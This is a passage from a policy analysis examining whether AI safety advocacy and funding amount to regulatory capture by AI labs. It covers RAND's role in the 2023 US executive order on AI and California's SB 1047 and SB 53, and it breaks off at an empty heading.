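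The $16 million in gifts probably mattered more to RAND's work on AI than its share of the budget suggests. RAND takes in more than $300 million a year, mostly from government, and most of that income pays for work that clients have commissioned. Matheny could spend the gifts at his own discretion. He used them for a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for the study of China, and a fund for research on emerging technology and security.

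Politico reported in December that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts and had worked on Section 4 of the executive order on AI in particular. That section required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for testing AI, and required developers to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. It also covered foreign customers of American cloud companies and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. An unnamed AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone from technical assistance to an "influence operation", a phrase that Liberty Nation, a partisan site, repeated.

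RAND did not deny contributing to Biden's executive order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports that its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said RAND does research on important subjects and shares the results. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, and a spokesperson later said that Matheny personally had "no role" in crafting the order. But at an internal meeting in October 2023, according to the Washington Examiner, Matheny had said that RAND's analyses had "informed" a key executive action due the following week.

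Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded RAND's records in a letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He pointed out that Biden's order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when officials must have been well into drafting it. They could have taken RAND's ideas, or Alstott could have been recommending in public what he already knew they favoured.

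Cruz's letter is unreliable on who was connected to whom. It describes Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it has never been. It also says Matheny sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company but may elect some of its directors. Matheny had already left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

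Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust while RAND was helping with the 2023 executive order on AI. Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy officer who recommended both of the 2023 gifts to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board at the time. Tasha McCauley, who held a part-time research post at RAND, was on OpenAI's board until that November. These overlaps are the most serious part of the affair. Two people with formal duties towards Anthropic decided how a think tank would be funded and run while its staff were drafting rules that would apply to Anthropic. Few people would have accepted such an arrangement in banking or pharmaceuticals.

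It is much less clear what the labs gained from the order. Its reporting duty applied only to training runs larger than any then known, so start-ups were exempt. The leading labs had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models before release and to share information about risks, so the new duty required little more of them. That slightly supports the critics, since a lab might like a rule it already follows, but a rule that covers only the largest companies cannot protect them from small competitors.

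The two investigations establish that one foundation with personal and financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI paid for a good deal of the AI expertise available to Congress and the White House in 2023, and that people it funded helped write federal policy. They are good evidence of access and show that the conditions for the dependence claim existed, but they do not show that a lab asked for any provision, saw a draft or got a rule weakened.

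Later disclosures have not supplied the missing step either. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records released under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny, while at the White House, had brought in Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Open Philanthropy had given that centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration in 2025 urging it to keep them. But the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, and he had begun the work years before Anthropic's letter. Buchanan said he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them.

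### The argument from displacement

The AI-ethics version of the charge is that AI companies benefit from fear of catastrophe, even if they neither encouraged it nor instructed anyone. Legislators and journalists have limited time, so once they take seriously a catastrophe that might kill everyone, they put it ahead of rules on discrimination, surveillance, working conditions and the use of people's data. Those rules would cost AI companies money immediately, while a rule about future superhuman systems would cost them nothing until such systems exist.

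Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell gave an early and influential statement of this view. Their 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that large language models reproduce the prejudices in their training data and mislead readers with fluent text. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The four replied within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated material, but thought that hype and fearmongering overshadowed them. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds shifts responsibility from companies to machines. They wanted attention on how companies were already exploiting workers, taking data without consent, filling the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrating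 power. They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce.

The AI Now Institute is a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies. Its *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that industry persuaded the US government to regulate AI "in lockstep with and led by industry-centered expertise", and gives the federal AI Safety Institute's testing agreements with labs as an example. AI Now's programme, as set out in Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, includes bans on the worst uses of AI, testing before deployment, limits on collecting and reusing data, and strict antitrust enforcement. The data limits and antitrust enforcement would threaten a large lab's business far more directly than a duty to report training runs.

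The fullest recent version of this criticism comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates harm from automated systems. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) direct it at longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. They object that longtermists treat superhuman AI as inevitable when whether to build it is a political choice. They also object to longtermist arithmetic. If the future could hold 10<sup>16</sup> people, a measure that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million saves ten billion lives in expectation, more than everyone now alive, and no law against discrimination can compete with that. They argue that the probability is only somebody's opinion and that human dignity cannot be included in such a calculation.

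Loi and colleagues think companies find this convenient, because their profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone. They cite Horizon's forerunner, an Open Philanthropy fellowship, as a channel of influence. It placed Max Katz in Senator Heinrich's office in 2022, and Schumer later chose Heinrich to help lead the Senate's work on AI. The example is weak, because Heinrich had helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, which is enough to explain Schumer's choice.

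The objection to longtermist arithmetic has some force, but most concern about severe risk does not depend on that arithmetic. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. The argument about profits also covers only the catastrophe, not the measures meant to prevent it. A six-month pause would have cost OpenAI a great deal of money, and no leading lab agreed to one.

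Companies that want to avoid regulation have found a better argument than extinction, which is that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this claim the "Regulation Sacrifice" and describes both companies and governments using it to dismantle rules. IBM, Meta and their allies used a version of it against licences. Someone who believes that advanced AI may kill everyone is unlikely to support that argument.

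### Does concern about catastrophe crowd out other rules?

The best experiment so far on the displacement argument went against it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" in 2025. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more to begin with. This is solid evidence about public opinion, but limited evidence about a Senate office with two people working on technology, or about a foundation's budget, where a dollar for one cause is unavailable to another.

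The legislative record is mixed. Biden's order contained the provisions RAND had worked on, but also whole sections on civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI that affects people's rights or safety, and that May Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act against intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes, but it had not yet passed a law on catastrophic risk. Rules on present harms might still have gone further without competition from catastrophic risk. But if concern about catastrophic risk was crowding them out, one would expect it to have led to some legislation in Congress first.

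The two sets of rules also had the same opponents. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed its civil rights sections along with its safety sections. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes the replacement as deregulatory and notes that the administration also remade the federal safety institute with a different remit. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that near-term and long-term work could in theory inform each other, but they think longtermist methods prevent it. They also suggest that longtermists neglect slower routes to disaster, such as the erosion of democracy, but admit that this claim needs empirical research.

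### Companies that use the language of safety

The ethics critics have a stronger case when they write about the companies. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, study how technologies that companies present as protective also help them escape or shape the law. They take the framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who used it in 2003 to explain how file-sharing software got around copyright. Some technologies help companies avoid the law. In 2018, for instance, Google and Mastercard used encryption to match online advertisements with purchases in shops, and Google argued that neither company could see the other's personal data. Privacy laws generally apply to data that can identify someone, so the encryption let Google argue that these laws did not apply.

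Other technologies help companies change laws before they are passed, and Yew and Judge put safety evaluations in this group. They describe a circular argument in which labs promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, implying that the tests are rigorous enough to rely on, but respond to proposals for binding rules by saying that the science of testing is "nascent" and needs more research first. OpenAI told the US government this in 2023, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told California much the same in 2024. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have also paid for some of the research meant to advance the science, through a fund that gives grants to independent researchers.

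Yew and Judge criticise open-source releases as well as closed labs. They count these releases among the same tactics because Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final text exempts much of it. They do not argue that the tests are useless or that anyone is lying. Judge works at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Yew is partly based there. Open Philanthropy gave the centre, one of the oldest academic centres for AI safety, much of its initial funding. So at least some researchers in the field that Open Philanthropy funds are willing to criticise the labs by name.

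Nearly all the conduct Yew and Judge describe is by the companies themselves. A lab that cites immature science to delay a law is using the language of safety for its own ends, but a safety group serves the lab's interests only if it helps with the delay. An evaluator might help unintentionally if its tests make a voluntary promise look sufficient. Yew and Judge compare such evaluators to the credit-rating agencies that depended on fees from the banks whose bonds they rated. The advocacy groups were mostly asking legislators to act sooner. Amodei's warning against legislating "too prescriptively, too early" was a response to California's SB 1047, a bill that safety groups had sponsored.

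## California's SB 1047, 2024

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans, and to pay damages if their carelessness led to a catastrophe. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August by about three to one in each house, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill is a good test of the direction claim because safety groups openly sponsored it and the large labs had to decide whether to back it.

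### The sponsors and their template

In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organisations that help write it and lobby for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, a youth movement then called Encode Justice. The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit with several million dollars in grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre had organised the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed. Encode told legislators that the bill would promote practices the leading companies already followed, and it later recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support it.

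The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, campaigns against economic inequality and concentrated markets and is not a safety group. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for an April hearing, includes the group's complaint that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power and large models that start-ups needed. The bill addressed this by planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and by requiring cloud companies and developers of the largest models to publish uniform prices and not to favour some customers over others. Anyone designing the bill to protect large AI companies from competition would have left out both provisions.

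The labs did contribute to the bill indirectly. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that its duties followed "responsible best practices pioneered by leading developers". Its central requirement, a written safety plan, resembled a policy that Anthropic had published in September 2023 with advice from the evaluator now called METR, so both a lab and a safety group could claim the idea. Critics can fairly say that the bill would have made the leading labs' practices compulsory for their competitors, but it let each developer decide most of what its own plan contained, so a competitor would not have had to copy Anthropic's.

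### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as many operations.

Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it from theft, build the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test the model and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a version of the protocol that left out trade secrets and details that would endanger the public. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and add suitable safeguards. It could not release a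 model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

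After release, the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year, send the state's attorney general an annual statement signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill protected employees from reprisal if they reported violations to the state. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could fine the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. The bill did not require permission to train or release a model, unlike the licensing that OpenAI had asked for in 2023.

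Legislators changed the text several times on the way.

| | March 2024 | June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or similar performance | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million | As in June |
| Developer's duty | Rule out dangerous capabilities or take precautions | Give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Take "reasonable care" against it |
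| Shutdown | The model and its copies and derivatives | The model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only what the developer controls |
| Outside audits | Optional | Compulsory from 2028 | Compulsory from 2026 |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The division, under a board of five | A board of nine and an existing state agency |
| Fines before any harm | Yes | Yes | Only for an imminent threat |

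One of the June changes favoured the leading labs, though apparently not by design. The earlier text let a developer claim an exemption before training if its model would be weaker than one that had already qualified as safe, which made it easier for companies behind the frontier to comply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) called it confusing to ask developers to assess a model that did not yet exist, and the committee removed the exemption. A company that was catching up would then have had to do the same testing as the leader.

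### Start-ups and the $100 million threshold

The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose funders include Google, told legislators that SB 1047 would "entrench the largest incumbent players". It argued that a start-up would find it easier to become an incumbent's customer than its competitor, because the early text put most duties on companies that trained their own models and few on companies that built on someone else's. This argument about incentives is reasonable, but Google, one of the incumbents that the bill would supposedly have entrenched, opposed it.

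Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most detailed case in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote that large companies have "armies of lawyers" for such duties while start-ups must pay outside counsel. He argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect start-ups, because even young ones routinely spent more than that on training. His evidence was that several had raised more than $100 million from investors, but this does not show that they spent that much on computing power for one model.

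Ramaswamy also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded a second threshold, of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and that many more soon would. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning, or further training, of models the bill already covered. None of his three examples had used enough computing power to be covered. His claim that the law would bind anyone who modified a covered model was also wrong, since the duties fell on whoever did the original training or a very large amount of fine-tuning.

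He was right that developers use more computing power every year, about four times as much by the figures he cited. But the bill covered a model only if it passed both the computing and cost thresholds. If 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost $100 million one year and $50 million two years later, a company that caught up with the leaders at the lower price would be exempt. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations but not the $100 million threshold, which would rise with inflation.

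The $100 million threshold avoids a problem with the danger-based threshold in the 2023 licensing paper, which would have reached smaller companies as training became cheaper. The sponsors gave up some safety to avoid this problem. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that if dangerous models became cheaper than $100 million to train, the legislature would have to pass another law to cover them.

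The claim about the bill's effect therefore fails for ordinary start-ups. It is stronger for mid-sized developers just above the threshold, because fixed costs such as audits would have been a heavier burden for them than for Google. The fines would not have put smaller developers at the same disadvantage, since they were proportional to the cost of the model.

### Who answers for an altered copy?

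Open-source advocates had a better argument. Suppose Meta spends $200 million on a model and publishes its weights. A stranger then spends $50,000 fine-tuning away the safeguards and uses the result to attack a power grid. Under SB 1047, Meta would count as a developer but the stranger would not, because the fine-tuning was far too small. A court would ask whether Meta had taken reasonable care to prevent its model, and copies derived from it, from causing such harm. Since Meta could not monitor or cut off users of a published model, its only reliable precaution might be to withhold the weights.

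Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could meet this duty. Under the June version of the bill, the original developer remained responsible for a model until someone else fine-tuned it with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly a third of the minimum for a covered model. The staff compared this threshold with what little was known about GPT-4. According to a leak, OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Yet OpenAI told customers that fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of that training data. The staff wrote of guaranteeing a model's safety across so wide a range of changes, "It is not clear that this is possible."

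The amendments solved part of the problem. Open-source developers had feared that they would have to build a "kill switch" into models running on other people's computers. In June, the committee told them they could "rest easy" because the duty applied only to models that developers controlled. Ramaswamy correctly pointed out that the text set this limit for derivatives but not for the original model. Legislators extended it to the original model in August.

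The drafters also added a condition that fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million before responsibility passed to whoever did it. This would have made little difference at first, because if 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> cost about $30 million, well over the new minimum. They put the same condition into the definition of a derivative. Read literally, the definition then excluded cheaply fine-tuned copies, which looks like a mistake, since cheap fine-tuning was what worried the committee.

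So the objection still applied after the amendments, but more narrowly. A developer taking "reasonable care" could still publish a model if careful tests found no serious danger. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that usually defends open software, registered in June as willing to support the bill with amendments. But the duty would have burdened labs that published their weights more than labs that didn't, and it could have deprived small companies of the free models they built on. Whether the duty was worth these drawbacks depends on how dangerous the models would be.

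### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

| Who | Position | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI | Support, by April 2024 | The risks are real, and the bill is a sensible way to reduce them |
| Future of Life Institute | Support, by April | Developers need oversight, including compulsory outside audits |
| Meta | Opposition, June | Developers could not publish models without unacceptable liability |
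| Google | Opposition, summer | Some of the duties are not technically feasible |
| Anthropic | Support if amended, 23 July; cautiously favourable, 21 August | Catastrophic risk needs regulation, but the first text was too prescriptive |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposition, 2 August | The bill would burden start-ups and open-source developers |
| Fei-Fei Li, Stanford computer scientist | Opposition, August | The bill would harm open-source work and academic research |
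| OpenAI | Opposition, 21 August | The federal government should regulate frontier AI |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Support, late August | Governments should regulate AI like any other risk to the public |

OpenAI came out against the bill after the August amendments had weakened it. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) stressed its support for federal regulation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Congress was not close to passing a comparable bill, so waiting for federal law would in practice have left California without such a law for the time being.

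Two days later, former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders criticised the company in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024). They pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading labs urged Newsom to sign it. Many lab staff thus sided with safety groups against their employers, although critics often treat friendships between such staff and safety groups as ties to the companies.

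Musk's support for the bill surprised many people. Fortune (2024) quotes him as calling it a "tough call" that would upset some people. xAI was training very large models, so the bill would soon have applied to it. As the newest of the major labs, it also had less compliance work to build on than its rivals. The bill was therefore unlikely to help xAI by keeping out competitors, though Musk was in a bitter dispute with OpenAI and may have enjoyed opposing the company.

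Leading Democrats also opposed the bill, among them the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. In a letter on 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but still saw "substantial problems". TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and at least a dozen other trade associations lobbied against it.

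### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if legislators made all of its changes. It wanted to replace what it called "pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Each company would have to publish a safety plan and tell the truth about it, but the state would not decide what a good plan contained. If a weakness in the plan then contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability.

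Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices. Its executives had spent months on the company's own policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic argued that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models would do worse and might lock the industry into bad methods. This is a serious argument, but deterrence works poorly for the largest harms. A company worth $20 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can lose only $20 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. The letter dismayed some safety advocates, and one reader on a safety forum asked for evidence that Anthropic had really written it.

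Comparing Anthropic's letter with the final text shows how much it obtained.

| Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| No fines for a poor plan before harm occurs or is imminent | Adopted |
| Count the quality of the plan when judging "reasonable care" | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but other state bodies took some of its powers |
| Drop the rules on uniform prices | Adopted |
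| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Publish plans, with sensitive parts removed | Adopted |
| Make fine-tuners responsible above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted: a $10 million minimum |
| Replace deletion of a model, as a penalty, with secure storage | Partly adopted: the text mentions neither |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Rejected |
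| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers and exclude contractors | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | Rejected |
| Drop the open-ended category of "other grave harms" | Rejected |
| Let the state only raise the computing threshold | Rejected |

Wiener said that the amendments did "not reflect 100%" of Anthropic's requests but that he had accepted a number of very reasonable ones, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

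The change to enforcement weakened the safety groups' bill by removing much of its power to punish companies. The main loss, described in Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, was that the attorney general could no longer sue a company for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group, also said the change loosened legal liability. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to comply, and the final text allowed this more broadly than the June version, which had permitted such orders only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat. The bill also gained some transparency, since the public would see the safety plans, and compulsory audits would start two years earlier than under the June text.

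Two of Anthropic's positions also support the moat charge more than its defenders usually admit. An amendment made at its request removed pricing rules that were meant to help start-ups compete. Anthropic correctly said the rules had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but they would have constrained cloud companies including Amazon and Google, which were among its largest investors. It also called shared liability for what other people did with a model the core of its proposal. Anthropic keeps its weights private and can monitor its users, so it could bear that liability more easily than Meta could. Anthropic's letter does not show an intention to hurt competitors in either case, and the liability was in the bill before Anthropic sent the letter.

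On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) sent Newsom a second letter, signed by Amodei. He described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He expected the cost of compliance to be manageable for companies like his and noted that the bill largely exempted smaller ones. He still worried that the state might use audits and court orders to impose rigid standards. He would have preferred federal rules but doubted that Congress would act in time, since he thought serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away.

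Amodei's warning against legislating "too prescriptively, too early" comes from this letter. In the next sentence he also gave a reason to support the bill: because the science was immature, there was a benefit in pushing companies to invest in it. Anthropic still stopped short of plainly endorsing the bill. A year later, when it supported a different bill, Anthropic wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" SB 1047, although Amodei had told Newsom that the details of the safety plans were up to the companies. In December 2026, Amodei was still explaining his part in the amendments.

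### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

In July 2024 the news site Pirate Wires reported that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing and securing AI models. Critics accused him of promoting a law that would create customers for his own business. In response, Hendrycks gave up his shares, which one sympathetic account valued at about $20 million, and said he would continue advising the company without pay. He also challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their AI investments.

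The conflict of interest was real, and he should have dealt with it before his organisation sponsored the bill. He resembled one of Yandle's bootleggers more than a foundation-funded researcher does, because a law that required testing could have made him richer. But a company that sells safety tests profits from strict rules, and most of the labs wanted looser ones. Critics thought compulsory audits were the provision most likely to benefit Gray Swan, but the record shows another origin for them. The Future of Life Institute had asked for them by April, and the Assembly committee added them to the bill in June. In the same submission, the institute warned that private donations to CalCompute could "implicitly facilitate regulatory capture" by large technology companies.

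Hendrycks had a more direct tie to a lab, as a safety adviser to xAI for a token salary. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, later supported the bill. This is the only case in which a lab with a personal link to a sponsor took the sponsor's side, but Musk had called for AI regulation for years, and he endorsed the bill only after legislators had finished amending it.

Opponents of the bill also had conflicts of interest. Fei-Fei Li attacked it in an article that did not mention that she had founded World Labs, an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

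### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting or for important decisions.

Newsom's first reason, that the bill left out small developers, is the reverse of the moat charge. Critics had complained for months that the bill would burden those developers, and hardly anyone on either side had asked him to cover them. If this had been his main concern, he would have wanted the next bill to reach further. Instead, he signed a successor that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls "much narrower". Several wealthy technology investors had lobbied him to veto SB 1047,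 including Ron Conway, a longtime donor to his campaigns. Nobody has shown that they changed his mind, but the companies and investors who opposed the bill got the veto they wanted.

### What the labs' opposition refutes

OpenAI, Google and Meta did not direct the safety groups behind SB 1047. They opposed the bill, although they were three of the companies most likely to gain from rules that kept out competitors. Their trade associations also lobbied against it, and the governor vetoed it. Both facts count against the possibility that the companies privately hoped it would pass. The labs had already promised to do much of what the bill required, so the main new burden was that a court could enforce those promises.

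Anthropic influenced the bill only after others had written it, mostly by making it less strict. This fits poorly with the theory that labs use safety groups to obtain tough rules. It is closer to capture as Wei and colleagues define it, but only if the weaker bill was worse for the public, which depends on whether deterrence would have worked as well as Anthropic expected.

The bill's thresholds are better evidence of its effect than the labs' opposition, which does not settle the question. The thresholds would have protected ordinary start-ups well but done less for mid-sized developers, and anyone who published a very large model's weights would still have faced extra risk.

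The SB 1047 case also reveals little about dependence. The sponsors were willing to fight OpenAI, Google and Meta, but they kept supporting the bill after Anthropic's amendments weakened it. They may have done so out of loyalty to the lab that many safety advocates liked best, or because a weaker bill had a better chance of becoming law. The case doesn't show which explanation is right, because no other lab offered its support in return for changes.

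## California's SB 53 and OpenAI's subpoenas, 2025

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, a little over three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The first version kept only the vetoed bill's protection for employees who report dangers at AI companies and its plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The state senate passed it 37 to 0. Newsom signed a much longer version on 29 September.

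The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the early version of SB 53 lists three sponsors. Two of them, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047. The third, the Secure AI Project, a new safety group that works on state laws, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

Most of what Wiener added came from a report that Newsom had commissioned after his veto. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025 they recommended that AI companies disclose more about their models' risks, report serious incidents and let outsiders evaluate their safety measures. On 9 July Wiener put versions of these ideas into SB 53, and Encode AI (2025) welcomed the change the same day.

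### What the law requires

The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of the duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, must also have had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (enacted text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework explains how the company tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects its models from theft. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of risk from models it uses internally.

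SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve an AI model that gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

Developers above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. They must also publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

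| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No rule beyond the developer's own framework |
| Ability to shut a model down | Compulsory | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
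| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, later 30% | $1 million per violation |

Wiener weakened SB 53 between the summer and its passage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 11 September, lists the changes he made "to address opposition concerns". He removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, although the governor's experts had stressed outside evaluation. He cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. He also removed whistleblower protections for contractors, including outside testers and auditors,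 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which spared mid-sized developers most of the compliance work.

### Did the law cost the labs anything?

SB 53 probably didn't require much that the major developers weren't already doing. The law includes a finding that they had "already voluntarily established" the use of safety frameworks. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. Amodei told KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, that measuring AI risks and being open about the tests was something Anthropic "actually already does".

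SB 53's main novelty is that it lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own framework or misleading people about it. The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could receive one, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that took $100 million of computing power to train could have led to a $10 million fine. A lab can also rewrite its framework at any time, even to withdraw a promise, as long as it publishes and justifies any important change within 30 days.

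Anthropic argued that without the law, labs might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the law would create "a level playing field". The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, so even if Anthropic wanted its rivals to bear burdens it had already accepted, as a suspicious reader might infer, those rivals would be large companies such as Meta and xAI. Amodei gave this distinction between large and small companies as one reason for his support, saying, "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition".

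SB 53 also avoids most of the open-source problem in SB 1047. A company that publishes its model's weights must explain how it assesses and manages the risks, but the law has no general duty of care that would make it responsible for copies that others alter. The effect claim is therefore weaker for SB 53 than for licensing or SB 1047. A developer just above $500 million still pays more relative to its size than Google does, but for documents and reports, not for audits or waiting for permission.

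The complaint about small developers changed direction. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, told legislators that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms could build powerful and possibly risky models, and quoted the governor's experts, who had also warned against thresholds based on developer size. This is a reasonable point about safety, but it means that associations representing some of the largest technology companies wanted the law to cover smaller developers, while the safety groups sponsored a bill that mostly exempted them.

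### Where the labs stood

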